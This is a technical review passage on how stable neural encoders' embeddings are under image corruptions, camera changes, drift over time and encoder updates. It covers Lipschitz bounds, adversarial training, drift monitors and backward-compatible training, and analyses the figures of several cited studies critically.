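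A bound that infers the true state from the perceived one depends on how often the machine visits each state. Suppose the head outputs zero offset both at the lane centre and one metre to the left, where it confuses two painted lines. If 99% of the samples with this output come from the centre, a Gaussian fit gives a mean offset of 1 centimetre and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. A range of three standard deviations then excludes the position one metre away. If a new controller often takes the machine there, the estimate will often be wrong by about a metre, despite its narrow range.

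A contract handles this better, because the output at a given position in given light is the same however often the car goes there. But its conformance rate is an average over the sampled states, and a new controller may keep the car mostly in the 10% of states that the contract misses.

### What the trials show about new environments

The trials vary only conditions that their designers chose in advance. The landing studies tested combinations of light, sun and snow, so their operating domains give no assurance about a wet lens or a runway with different markings. To use such a domain in flight, the aircraft would also need to check whether the current conditions lie inside it. It would have to measure the brightness and the sun's angle, which a simulator provides as exact numbers.

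The ranking argument of conformal prediction can use data from n environments to support an error bound for the next environment from the same population, with a probability of at most n/(n + 1). That limit is 67% for a third airport when the data come from two, and 50% for a second office when they come from one. A probability of 99% requires data from at least 99 environments, however many images each contributes.

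Leeman and colleagues propose recalibrating only the error bound in a new environment, leaving the encoder and the small network unchanged. The high coverage from 50 images suggests that recalibration could require few images, but those images came from the same simulated car park as the test. Recalibration also requires images with known positions, so someone has to survey the new place before the robot can rely on the bound. If the error there is large, the new bound will be correct, but the controller may find no path that satisfies it.

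## Experiments that perturb the input and measure the embedding

An engineer can test an encoder's stability without any theory by altering images in a controlled way and measuring how far their embeddings move. The engineer also has to record whether the system's decision changed, because a small displacement may change the decision even when a larger one does not.

These experiments can disprove a claimed bound with one image but cannot prove it, however many images are tested. If perturbing 2,000 randomly chosen frames never changes the system's decision, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of all frames for which the decision would change is still 0.15%.

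### A hazard detector for driving

Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, tested a detector built on CLIP, whose image and text encoders give a photograph and a matching caption similar embeddings. The detector compares a road image with eleven short descriptions. Six describe hazards, such as a cyclist in the lane, and five describe harmless scenes, such as a clear lane ahead. Its score is

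Λ(x) = highest similarity to a hazard description − highest similarity to a harmless one,

where similarity is the dot product of unit-length embeddings. A positive score means a hazard. CLIP's image encoder stays frozen, and the comparison with the descriptions acts as the head.

Richards applied seven kinds of corruption at five severities to 2,000 images from the driving dataset BDD100K, producing 70,000 altered images. For each altered image, Richards recorded the embedding displacement, the change in Λ and whether the verdict changed. The table gives the correlations between displacement and the size of the change in Λ, with 95% intervals. The last two columns split the changed verdicts into hazards that disappeared and hazards that appeared.

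| Corruption | Mildest to strongest | Rank correlation | Linear correlation | Verdicts changed | Hazard lost | Hazard added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | quality 90 to 10 | 0.711 ± 0.027 | 0.618 ± 0.031 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Downsampling | to 90% or 20% of size | 0.615 ± 0.035 | 0.572 ± 0.034 | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Gaussian blur | width 1 to 8 | 0.587 ± 0.038 | 0.563 ± 0.035 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
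| Low light | 80% to 20% brightness | 0.553 ± 0.037 | 0.524 ± 0.037 | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Motion blur | filter size 3 to 25 | 0.455 ± 0.042 | 0.451 ± 0.041 | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Fog | density 0.15 to 0.75 | 0.348 ± 0.044 | 0.360 ± 0.044 | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Occlusion | 5% to 60% covered | 0.266 ± 0.049 | 0.283 ± 0.047 | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |

Displacement predicts the effect on the score fairly well for JPEG compression and poorly for occlusion. The ranking by displacement accounts for about half of the variation in the ranking by score change under compression, but only 7% under occlusion (these are squared rank correlations). Both figures may overstate how well displacement predicts the effect. Displacement and score change both grow with the severity of the corruption, so if the correlations pool all five severities, as the description suggests, part of each correlation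 reflects only this shared growth.

Motion blur made the detector stop reporting a hazard in a fifth of all images, while occlusion mostly made it report new ones. A car whose planner trusted this detector would fail to brake in the first case and brake unnecessarily in the second. Richards had no labels for the true hazards, though, so a lost hazard is one that the detector reported on the clean image, correctly or not. A patch over 60% of the image also removes real information, so some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable.

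On a plot of score change against displacement, the points fill a cone. Large changes in the score occurred only with appreciable displacement, but images with equal displacement had very different score changes, especially under motion blur and occlusion. The upper edge of the cone has to exist. If one hazard description h and one harmless description n give the highest similarities before and after the corruption, the score is the dot product of the image embedding with g(h) − g(n), the difference of the two text embeddings. Then

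change in Λ ≤ ‖g(h) − g(n)‖ · displacement.

Richards estimates this factor at 0.70 to 1.10, depending on the descriptions, and worries that the bound fails when a different description scores highest. Under the most severe motion blur, the highest-scoring hazard description stayed the same for only 30.6% of images. But the bound still holds with the largest factor over all pairs of descriptions, because the score takes maximums and minimums of such dot products, and neither operation can raise a Lipschitz constant.

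From the plot, Richards read a slope of 0.05 to 0.07 for the measured edge of the cone. The guaranteed bound is therefore at least ten times too loose for these corruptions.

### Harmless and harmful directions

A two-dimensional example shows why a large change in an embedding can be harmless and a small one harmful. Suppose the lane-keeping car's embedding has two entries, z₁ and z₂, and the head outputs an offset of 2·z₁ metres. The head does not use z₂, which follows the brightness of the sky. At dusk the embedding moves a distance of 5, from (0.1, 3) to (0.1, −2), and the reported offset stays at 20 centimetres. A smear on the lens moves the embedding only one-fiftieth as far, from (0.1, 3) to (0, 3), but the reported offset drops to zero.

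When the head returns a label, the effect of a perturbation also depends on where the embedding starts. Suppose the head reports a hazard whenever z₁ is positive. Moving the embedding left by 0.03 from (0.02, 3) changes the label, but moving it left by 0.9 from (1, 3) does not. The flip rate therefore depends on how many clean images have embeddings close to the boundary, so Richards also recorded the change in the score.

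For any linear head with weight vector w, a displacement d changes the output by

w · d = ‖w‖ · ‖d‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the displacement and w. The familiar bound Kη assumes the worst case, cos θ = 1. In the driving study, ‖w‖ was at least 0.70 and the slope at most 0.07, so the cosine was at most about 0.1. Ignoring changes of the leading description, at least 99% of the squared displacement lay in directions that the hazard score does not use. This is not surprising in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

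An attacker can look for the exceptional perturbation that moves the embedding along w, so the small average cosine is no protection against attacks.

### Unchanged answers over displaced embeddings

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, looked for large displacements behind stable outputs. They tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, and read the embedding from the last layer of the language model, after it has processed both image and question. Nearly the whole model thus counts as the encoder. They used four measures:

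- Embedding stability is the cosine similarity and Euclidean distance between the embeddings of the original and the altered image, at five positions before and within the answer.
- Smoothness is the sum of squared distances between the embeddings of neighbouring image patches, also called Dirichlet energy.
- Control drift is the distance between the embeddings of randomly paired, unrelated images, which gives the displacement a scale.
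- Drift to the prior is a movement of the answers towards those that the model gives for a blank image.

The main tests used the two-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-2B on about 14,000 images. The table compares it with Gemma-3-4B. Displacement is the average cosine distance the embedding moves, as a share of the distance between unrelated images. The overlay is a phrase written on the image, naming an answer the model had not chosen.

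| Alteration | Qwen: answers changed | Qwen: displacement | Gemma: answers changed | Gemma: displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by up to 16 pixels | 6.2% | 4% | 9.7% | 10% |
| Scaling to 90% | 7.9% | 5% | 7.1% | 8% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 12.2% | 9% | 17.3% | 20% |
| Text overlay | 19.2% | 78% | 20.3% | 18% |

In Qwen, the overlay moved the embedding almost nine times as far as a rotation did but changed only 1.6 times as many answers. The overlay's average displacement was within 0.34 standard deviations of the distance between unrelated images, while the displacements from the other alterations differed from it by at least 3.5 standard deviations. Even so, four out of five answers stayed the same under the overlay.

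The 78% figure needs some caution because it is an average over all images, including those whose answer changed. But even if the embeddings behind the changed answers moved twice the distance between unrelated images, the others would still have moved by 49% of that distance on average. A greater difficulty is that the embedding averages over the words of a freely phrased answer, so it moves when the model words the same answer differently. Wani and colleagues acknowledge this and base their conclusions mainly on embeddings at other positions, including the last one before the answer begins. There, the overlay lowered the cosine similarity to 0.866, compared with 0.989 for a shift. This displacement is clear, but they don't report how it compares with the distance between unrelated images, because they make that comparison only for answer embeddings.

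The result is also much weaker in Gemma, where the overlay moved the embedding by 18% of the distance between unrelated images, slightly less than a rotation did. An overlay is an unusual perturbation because it can act as an instruction. Random letters in the same place changed only 6.4% of Qwen's answers, and an empty box changed 4.3%.

The smoothness measure adds little. Among images whose answer changed, its correlation with displacement was between 0.06 and 0.15 for shifts, scaling and rotations. Drift to the prior is more informative. When asked whether an object is in the picture, the model answers no for almost every blank image, and alterations also pushed its answers for real images toward no. This removed some false detections but also made the model miss objects that were there. Most corruptions in the driving study also suppressed detections.

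Higher accuracy did not make the models more stable. Qwen's four-billion-parameter model was more accurate than its two-billion-parameter model (65.4% versus 61.7%), but the overlay changed more of its answers (27.0% versus 19.2%). The overlay also changed more answers in Gemma's twelve-billion-parameter model than in its four-billion-parameter model (31.6% versus 20.3%).

### Which displacement a guarantee should bound

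Both mismatches suggest bounding the part of the displacement that the head uses. For a linear head with matrix W, the condition is

‖W · (f(x′) − f(x))‖ ≤ β for every x′ in P(x),

where β is in the units of the output. The car with the two-entry embedding would need 2·|change in z₁| to stay below 10 centimetres, and z₂ could move freely. A bound of η = 0.05 on the whole embedding would also be sufficient, but it would reject an encoder whose z₂ follows the sky. For a nonlinear head, the harmful directions change from place to place, so a verification tool has to take the encoder and head together.

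The separation requirement changes in the same way. Two positions that need different steering must have embeddings that differ along the directions the head uses, so a wide gap along z₂ would not help, because the head does not use z₂.

The narrower bound covers only one head. If the manufacturer adds a head for pedestrians that reads z₂, the old guarantee does not cover it. With several known heads, the condition must hold for all their matrices, and only a bound on the whole embedding covers a head that nobody has built yet. A monitor that raises an alarm when an embedding lies far from the training data is also a head, and it reads every direction, so at dusk it would raise the alarm even though the offset is correct.

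Training can influence the direction in which perturbations move an embedding. In *Copper-Policy*, Feng, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot's image representation to predict its own future values during a task, while a second network learned to compute the robot's actions from that representation and details of the current frame. They then altered 1,600 camera images in five ways, including camera shifts, blur and lighting changes, and computed the eight main directions in which the embedding moved. They also computed the eight main directions in which it moves as a task progresses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of directions overlapped by 0.187, compared with 0.798 for a version trained without prediction and an expected 0.021 for random directions.

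A linear classifier could still identify from the embedding which alteration an image had undergone, with 99.8% accuracy. But the average displacement fell from 0.344 to 0.134, and the share of its squared length along the task directions fell from 81% to 14%. This implies that the displacement along the task directions shrank roughly sixfold, from 0.31 to 0.05.

The gain in robustness was much smaller. In simulated tasks, prediction raised the success rate from 76.2% to 78.7% under camera changes and from 91.6% to 94.4% under image noise. One reason may be that the directions of change during a task are only a proxy for the directions the action network uses. The action network also receives details of the current frame through a separate path, which this analysis leaves out.

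### Adversarially trained encoders

Adversarial training puts the perturbation test inside the training loop. At each step, the program searches for a small change to the image that does the most damage, and then adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. The method FARE, from *Robust CLIP* (2024), applies this to the embedding itself. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) gives its objective as choosing the weights of f to minimize

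Σ max ‖f_CLIP(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ + δ)‖²,

where the sum runs over the training images and the maximum over all δ that change no pixel value by more than ε. Here f_CLIP is the original encoder with its weights fixed. FARE needs no labels, and a constant encoder would do badly, because the original embeddings differ from image to image. Since the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, a language model trained with CLIP can use the new encoder without retraining.

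If the distance in this formula is at most d for every allowed δ, including δ = 0, then the triangle inequality limits the embedding displacement to 2d. But training can only search for the worst δ and may miss it, so the encoder has no certificate, and its resistance to attacks is known only from tests.

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that the LLaVA model with the original CLIP encoder fails almost completely when pixel values change by up to eight grey levels, while FARE keeps relatively strong captioning performance. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the Euclidean size of such a change can reach about 12, far beyond the radius of 0.5 at which randomized smoothing certified some embeddings. The paper's method, DAFT, improves on FARE by only 1.8 points of CIDEr, a score for agreement with human captions, and by 1.4% in accuracy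 on questions about images.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that keeping the embeddings close to CLIP's limits what such methods can achieve. They dropped this requirement and trained LLaVA's connecting layer and language model to work with encoders that had been adversarially trained on web-scale image-caption pairs. Under strong attacks, the resulting models outperformed those with FARE-type encoders by 28 CIDEr points and by 11.7% in question-answering accuracy. The encoders also differ in size and amount of training data, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from dropping the requirement.

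Another of their results supports making the encoder robust first. Adversarially training the full LLaVA model with an ordinary CLIP encoder made it worse on both clean and attacked images, but the same training with a robust encoder raised question-answering accuracy under attack by another 4.3%.

Like the certificates, the training of these encoders covers small pixel changes but not a turned camera on the lane-keeping car.

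### Camera and lighting changes for robot policies

Benchmarks for robot policies, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements, include changes to the camera's position and angle. They record task success and usually don't measure the embedding, so they test perception and control together. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept a set of simulated robot-arm tasks fixed and changed only the hardware, in eleven ways and at five severities, with 500 attempts per condition. The table gives success rates for six of its nine policies, averaged over the severities. The scene camera was rotated by 2 to 25 degrees or moved by 5 to 50 degrees around the workspace, and the wrist camera's mount was twisted by 1 to 15 degrees.

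| Policy | Unchanged | Camera turned | Camera moved | Wrist camera twisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 86.7% | 74.2% | 67.4% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3% | 80.1% | 77.4% | 88.4% |
| OFT-Plus | 97.0% | 86.7% | 78.7% | 72.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6% | 70.1% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 32.9% | 29.5% | 82.3% |
| NORA | 83.8% | 24.9% | 11.6% | 84.0% |

Success on the unchanged tasks does not predict these results. X-VLA scores highest on them but loses two thirds of that score when the camera turns. Average success across all eleven changes and the eight policies that ran every task fell from 93.2% to 91.4% at the lowest severity, 76.7% at the middle severity and 50.9% at the highest.

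OFT-Plus has the same architecture as OpenVLA-OFT but was trained further on varied images, including different camera views. The extra training raised the success rate with a moved camera from 59.0% to 78.7%, but did not help when the angle between the camera and the arm was miscalibrated, which leaves the images unchanged.

When the camera turns, a cup appears elsewhere in the image, just as if someone had moved it. A policy that has learned to reach for a certain spot in the image then reaches for the wrong place, even if the embedding describes the image accurately. To find the cup's position relative to the arm, the policy has to detect the camera's movement and correct for it, so an embedding that discarded all information about that movement would not solve the problem.

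Changes in lighting do less harm than changes in camera view. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 85.8% under altered lighting and to 59.7% under altered camera views. For a version without the wrist camera, it fell from 95.3% to 68.2% and 16.8%, respectively. Fei and colleagues attribute the difference to the close view from the wrist, which changes little with the light. Three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts when the scene camera's image was completely black.

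The success rate can also stay nearly constant while many individual outcomes change. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) compares 80 pairs of attempts at household tasks, with and without each change. Under the strongest lighting change, successes fell from 59 to 57, but ten successes became failures and eight failures became successes. Some of these reversals may be due to chance variation between attempts.

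The timing of a change also matters in a closed loop, an effect that tests on single images cannot measure. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) reports that X-VLA's success rate was 68.2% with the original camera, 36.0% with a mild camera shift from the start, and 51.7% when the same shift came in the middle of the task. The later shift probably did less harm because the policy had already made progress from the familiar view.

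The size of a lighting change also depends on where one measures it. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) describes 80 attempts by a real robot arm under four policies, at the original room light and at about one eleventh of it. The cameras compensated for most of the change, so the recorded images were barely darker. A policy's success in the dim room is therefore little evidence that its encoder is stable, because the encoder's input hardly changed. An engineer who logs only the room light would mistake the camera's compensation for stability in the encoder.

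## Studies of drift over time and across encoder updates

The experiments so far compared an altered image with the original. Over years of service, a car's inputs also drift and its encoder is updated, and these comparisons don't capture either change.

### A bound for input drift

Suppose the Wasserstein distance between the July and January frames is W, so the best pairing of July with January frames leaves partners W apart on average. An encoder with Lipschitz constant L places partners at most L times as far apart as the frames were, so the partners' embeddings are at most L·W apart on average. The Wasserstein distance between the two populations of embeddings is the smallest average over all pairings, so it cannot be larger:

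D(July embeddings, January embeddings) ≤ L·W.

If the head has Lipschitz constant K, the average reported offset shifts by at most K·L·W.

An ordinary winter is enough to make W large, because W is at least the distance between the two populations' average images. Suppose the average January frame is 20 grey levels darker than the average July frame at every pixel. For colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, W is then at least 30. For a 1-Lipschitz encoder, the bound allows a drift of 30, which is uninformative if embeddings have unit length, since they are then never more than 2 apart. Even for the least sensitive lane-keeping system described earlier, with K·L = 0.012 metres per unit of pixel distance, the bound allows the average offset to shift by 37 centimetres.

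W is also hard to estimate once the car is on the road. The camera only supplies samples, and with so many pixels, two samples from the same population look far apart. Suppose a parked car records one scene in the morning and again in the afternoon, in identical light, with sensor noise of standard deviation one grey level in every pixel value. The two populations are the same, so W is zero. But the noise puts any two frames about 2.15 apart, so however we pair a thousand morning frames with a thousand afternoon frames, the average distance is about 2.15. Collecting more frames barely helps, because for data that vary in n independent directions, the error of such an estimate shrinks roughly as N^(−1/n), where N is the number of frames. With n = 10, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many frames.

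A bound set in July would also have to cover January frames that nobody has recorded yet. Once those frames exist, the engineer can run the encoder on them and compare the embeddings directly, without knowing L or W.

Even a W of zero would not guarantee correct steering. Suppose a garage refits the camera 10 centimetres to the left of its old place on the car. The controller steers until the road looks centred, which returns the camera to its old position in the lane but puts the car 10 centimetres too far to the right. The frames and embeddings look the same as before the repair, but the correct answer for each frame has changed. Researchers call this concept drift, and no comparison of frames or embeddings can reveal it.

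### How long accuracy lasts

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, measured how the accuracy of different architectures declines over time. Their image data were 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors, taken between 1905 and 2013, and the networks classified each student as male or female. They trained each network on all portraits up to a given year, tested it on every year, and repeated this for 104 cutoff years and five random seeds. They trained twelve networks from scratch, and for another nine they froze a pretrained encoder and trained only a linear head.

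The table shows selected results. Accuracy in the cutoff year is the reported later accuracy plus the reported accuracy loss. Because guessing would be right about half the time, the last column divides the loss by the network's cutoff-year accuracy minus 50%.

| Network | Type | Cutoff year | Later years | Loss in points | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-L | convolutional | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
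| ResNet-L | convolutional with skip connections | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 | 35% |
| MLP-S | no spatial structure | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| ConvNeXt-S | frozen, pretrained | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| CLIP-B32 | frozen, pretrained | 73.2% | 64.1% | 9.1 | 39% |
| DINOv3-S | frozen, pretrained | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that convolutional networks lose accuracy fastest because they pick up sharp details specific to their period, such as hairstyles, while frozen encoders decline more gradually. The losses in percentage points fit this account, but they don't show how far above chance each network started. DINOv3-S started at 66%, 16 points above chance, and lost half of that margin. CNN-L lost a third of its margin and was still the most accurate network on later years. Accuracy on later years is therefore a better guide than the loss for choosing an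 encoder for a long deployment.

The pattern in the averages over all cutoff years reverses for networks trained on portraits up to 1944. In that group, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points, more than any other family, while the convolutional networks lost 16.7. The frozen encoders may have been at a disadvantage at every cutoff year, because the portraits measured only 32 × 32 pixels, far smaller than the images such encoders usually receive. Drift does not always reduce accuracy. Convolutional networks trained on portraits up to 1978 were 5.3 points more accurate on later portraits than on those from 1978.

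Tests on text suggest that robustness over time depends on the task as much as on the encoder. Holzinger and Colletti also trained networks to predict star ratings from product reviews written between 2014 and 2023, and to classify scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025 by subject area. The frozen language encoder DeBERTa-v3 declined the least of all 19 networks on the reviews. On the abstracts, it lost 6.5 points of AUC (a measure of how well scores separate two classes), while most networks lost about 3.

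These figures all measure accuracy, not how far the embeddings moved. A frozen encoder gives a portrait the same embedding every year, so its accuracy falls because the old head misclassifies the embeddings of new portraits.

### Monitoring in embedding space

A monitor tries to notice such a decline while the system is running. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, keep two sets of inputs, a reference window recorded under normal conditions and a window of the most recent inputs. The current model embeds both. A statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares the two sets of embeddings. It starts from a similarity between embeddings u and v,

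k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2s²),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for embeddings much further apart than the scale s. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the recent window + average similarity within the reference window − 2 · average similarity between the windows.

If all three averages are 0.8, the result is zero and there is no sign of drift. If the recent embeddings have moved away and the average between the windows falls to 0.5, the result is 0.6.

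The controller uses this number and other signals, such as a rise in the model's uncertainty, to estimate the probabilities of four situations: no drift, changed inputs, changed correct answers, and drift in one subgroup only. Lamaakal and colleagues fit this step on simulated drift. The controller then picks an action by weighing its expected benefit against its cost. The costs are 0.2 units for recalibrating the model's confidence, 1 for adapting the weights to recent inputs, 1.5 for returning to an earlier model, 12 for retraining, and 0.05 for each label requested from a human.

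### What the risk certificate guarantees

Drift in the embeddings does not prove that the model is making more errors, so the controller also checks a sample of its recent predictions. It draws n of them uniformly at random from a window, obtains the correct labels and computes

U = share of errors among the n predictions + √( ln(π²n² / 6δₜ) / 2n ), where δₜ = 6δ / (π²t²)

and t is the time step. The square root is a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The values δₜ add up to δ over all time steps, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate in the window is at most U at every step at once. This remains true if the controller looks at the first labels before deciding whether to ask for more. As long as U is below a threshold τ, the model stays in use. Otherwise a fallback takes over, such as a human reviewer, and the controller schedules a return to an earlier model or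 retraining.

The certificate requires many labels. With τ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the values in the experiments, U stays below the threshold at the first step only if about 180 sampled predictions are all correct. At step 1,000 the number is about 370, because δₜ is much smaller by then.

The certificate also describes only the average error over past predictions. Suppose the window holds 1,000 predictions, the error rate has been 2%, and then a sudden change makes every prediction wrong. The error rate in the window passes 20% only after 184 wrong predictions, or about six seconds for a camera at thirty frames a second, and the certificate can remain valid until then. In the experiments, labels also arrived 50 steps late. The sample has to be random, so the controller cannot use fewer labels by checking only suspicious inputs.

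The table shows the results on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals with different equipment. A step counts as unsafe if the error rate is above 20%.

| Method | Total cost | Unsafe steps | Steps to detection | Steps to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm without action | 3.2 | 46 | 22 | 210 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 35 | 96 |
| Adapting at every step | 58.0 | 3 | 18 | 74 |
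| Controller without certificate | 18.7 | 7 | 19 | 98 |
| Controller with certificate | 24.6 | 0 | 20 | 62 |

The simple alarm went off almost as early as the full controller's, so most of the improvement comes from what happens after detection. The total cost of 24.6 units is probably an underestimate. At 0.05 units per label, it would cover at most 492 labels, but the certificate needs several hundred from each new window, so the total can hardly include all of them.

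On DomainNet, a set of object pictures in different styles, the controller with the certificate had one unsafe step, but accuracy in the worst-affected group of images fell to 61%. For a car, such a group could be all the frames taken in tunnels. Lamaakal and colleagues note that sampling within each group would give each its own guarantee, but would also require labels for every group.

A car would also need a source of correct offsets, such as a precise satellite receiver, and a fallback that works within about a second.

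### An embedding as its own alarm

If labels are too expensive, a system could rely on the movement of the embeddings alone. *Action Forcing* (Sundar, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how well this works on generated video. The team trained a world model, which continues a video according to steering commands, on footage from small delivery-style rovers in cities. Such continuations sometimes slip into another visual style and begin to look painted or like a computer game. To detect this, the team averaged the DINOv2 embeddings of up to 16 real frames at the start (a small reference window) and of 16 generated frames at the end (a small recent window), then computed the cosine distance between the two averages.

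People had marked 20 of 100 test videos as shifted in style. The displacement matched their labels with an AUC of 0.72, meaning that a randomly chosen shifted video had a larger displacement than a randomly chosen unshifted one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 20 shifted videos, the AUC is uncertain by about ±0.14. It may also be slightly too high, because Sundar and colleagues compared six measures on the same labels and kept the best.

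An AUC of 0.72 is useful for comparing video generators but too low for a reliable alarm. If the displacements in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that caught 80% of the shifts would also flag about half of the unshifted videos.

The displacement responds to more than the change of interest, like the monitor in the previous section that would raise an alarm at dusk. It registered changes in weather and lighting as shifts of style, which Sundar and colleagues consider permissible under some definitions. They excluded two of their 32 starting scenes because water and smears on the lens made the displacement uninterpretable, but a wet lens is one of the conditions in which a car most needs a warning.

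An alarm based on the encoder also fails to detect changes that the embeddings don't reflect. If the encoder gives a fogged road nearly the same embedding as a clear one, the head receives misleading input and the monitor raises no alarm. A constant encoder, which gives every input the same embedding, never triggers an alarm.

### How an encoder update defeats a fixed head

So far the encoder has stayed the same. Now suppose the manufacturer replaces it and keeps the old head. Take the two-entry embedding from the previous section, where z₁ follows the car's position, z₂ follows the brightness of the sky, and the head outputs an offset of 2·z₁ metres. The new encoder has learned the same features but turns every embedding by 90 degrees:

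(z₁, z₂) becomes (−z₂, z₁).

For two frames with old embeddings (a, b) and (c, d), the dot product was ac + bd. The new embeddings are (−b, a) and (−d, c), and their dot product is bd + ac. Every length, distance and cosine similarity is therefore unchanged. An image search that uses only the new encoder would return the same results.

The car's offset estimates, however, are now wrong. A frame taken 20 centimetres off centre used to have the embedding (0.1, 0.5), and the head correctly output 0.2 metres. The new embedding is (−0.5, 0.1), and the head outputs −1 metre. The head now computes the offset from the brightness of the sky, so its output stays at −1 metre wherever the car goes, until the sky changes. The error slope is therefore 1, as with a constant encoder, and the closed-loop guarantee fails.

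A Lipschitz constant does not limit how far an input's embedding moves when the encoder is updated. It only bounds how far apart a single encoder places two inputs, relative to the distance between them. The old and new encoders can have the same constant, and equally strong certificates for perturbed frames, yet embed the same frame very differently.

The manufacturer needs a separate bound κ with ‖f_new(x) − f_old(x)‖ ≤ κ for every frame x. The output then changes by at most Kκ. In the lane-keeping example with K = 2 metres per unit, κ plus the displacement η from perturbations must be at most 0.05. If the two encoders differ by κ₀ at a test frame and both have Lipschitz constant L, they differ by at most κ₀ + 2Lr at any frame within distance r of it.

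The drift monitor would also fail to detect this failure. Lamaakal and colleagues embed both windows with the current model, and MMD depends only on distances, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. This does no harm in their system because retraining also replaces the head. A monitor that kept the old reference embeddings could raise an alarm after a harmless update.

### Simulated updates of a text encoder

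Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, studied what happens when a head stays fixed while the embeddings under it change. They used two Qwen language models to turn 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, into unit-length embeddings with 896 or 1,024 entries. They then trained a logistic regression on the embeddings to recognize toxic comments. Its AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90.

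No encoder was really updated. To simulate an update, Sahoo and colleagues added a disturbance ε to each test embedding z and scaled the result back to unit length:

z_new = (z + ε) / ‖z + ε‖.

In the main version, every entry of ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Other versions move all embeddings in one fixed direction by a distance σ, or rotate them. Noise with σ below 0.01 lowered the AUC by less than 5%. At σ = 0.028 the AUC was 0.4975, no better than guessing, and it stayed near 0.5 for larger σ.

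The classifier's confidence was a poor indicator of its errors. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. Only 56% of predictions made with 90% confidence were correct. A logistic classifier converts a score to a probability, which is near 0 or 1 whenever the score is far from zero. Noise flips the sign of many scores without reducing their magnitude, so the resulting wrong predictions are about as confident as the correct ones were before.

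Sahoo and colleagues describe σ = 0.02 as a turn of about 1 degree, but by their formula, Gaussian noise of that size turns a unit vector by about 31 degrees, because its length across 896 entries is about 0.6. One degree fits only the version with a fixed direction, where the whole disturbance has length 0.02. Unless the experiment rescaled the noise in a way the formula omits, the collapse is a response to a large change.

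The reported AUC also fell to about 0.5 in the fixed-direction version, which is puzzling. This version moves every embedding by the same vector, which adds the same amount to every score. Scaling back to unit length can change the order of the scores only slightly, and AUC depends only on that order. The drop again suggests that the experiment differed from the formula.

A real update is also unlikely to look like independent noise. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not match the changes that fine-tuning or a new architecture produces. Noise destroys information, so even a newly trained head could recover only part of the lost accuracy, whereas a rotation preserves all the information. The finding about confidence does carry over to cameras, because the same arithmetic applies to any logistic head, whatever moved the embeddings.

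They also report that the instruction-tuned model made confident errors on 42.1% of all test comments, compared with 35.2% for the base model, and attribute the difference to the tuning. But the tuned model also has nearly seven times as many parameters, which could explain some or all of the difference.

### Rotating the new embeddings back

For the car whose embeddings turned by 90 degrees, the simplest remedy is to turn them back before they reach the head. The engineer runs both encoders on the same N frames, without needing any labels, and computes the matrix

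M = Σ f_old(xᵢ) · f_new(xᵢ)ᵀ.

Any matrix can be written as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation, where the rotations may include reflections. Removing the stretch from M gives the orthogonal matrix Q that minimizes the total squared distance between Q·f_new(xᵢ) and f_old(xᵢ). The same Q works for every head. Because Q preserves distances, all Lipschitz constants and certificates of the new encoder remain valid.

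The theorem of Maystre and colleagues, described at the start, bounds only an average mismatch over the test frames. If the root-mean-square mismatch is 0.01 over 1,000 frames, a single frame could still be off by 0.32, which could shift the reported offset by 63 centimetres for K = 2. The fit also needs at least as many frames as the embedding has entries, or part of Q is arbitrary. The engineer should measure the mismatch on frames not used in the fit.

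If the new encoder has stretched some directions, a general linear map fits better than a rotation, but it can amplify perturbations. A map that triples some distances can turn a certified displacement of 0.05 into 0.15.

### Backward-compatible training

The manufacturer can also prevent the mismatch during training. Backward-compatible training keeps the old head fixed and adds its error on the new embeddings to the loss:

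loss = error of the new head on f_new(x) + λ · error of the old head on f_new(x).

In the rotation example, the second term would be large, so training would push the new encoder towards the old orientation. A common variant penalizes the distance between f_new(x) and f_old(x) directly. The method is especially attractive for image search, where a company may have stored billions of old embeddings and want to avoid recomputing them. Queries embedded with the new encoder are usually required to find matches among the old embeddings at least as well as queries embedded with the old encoder did.

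Training guarantees nothing about frames outside the training set. A low loss shows that the old head works on average on the training images, but any bound for other frames has to come from held-out data or a verification tool.

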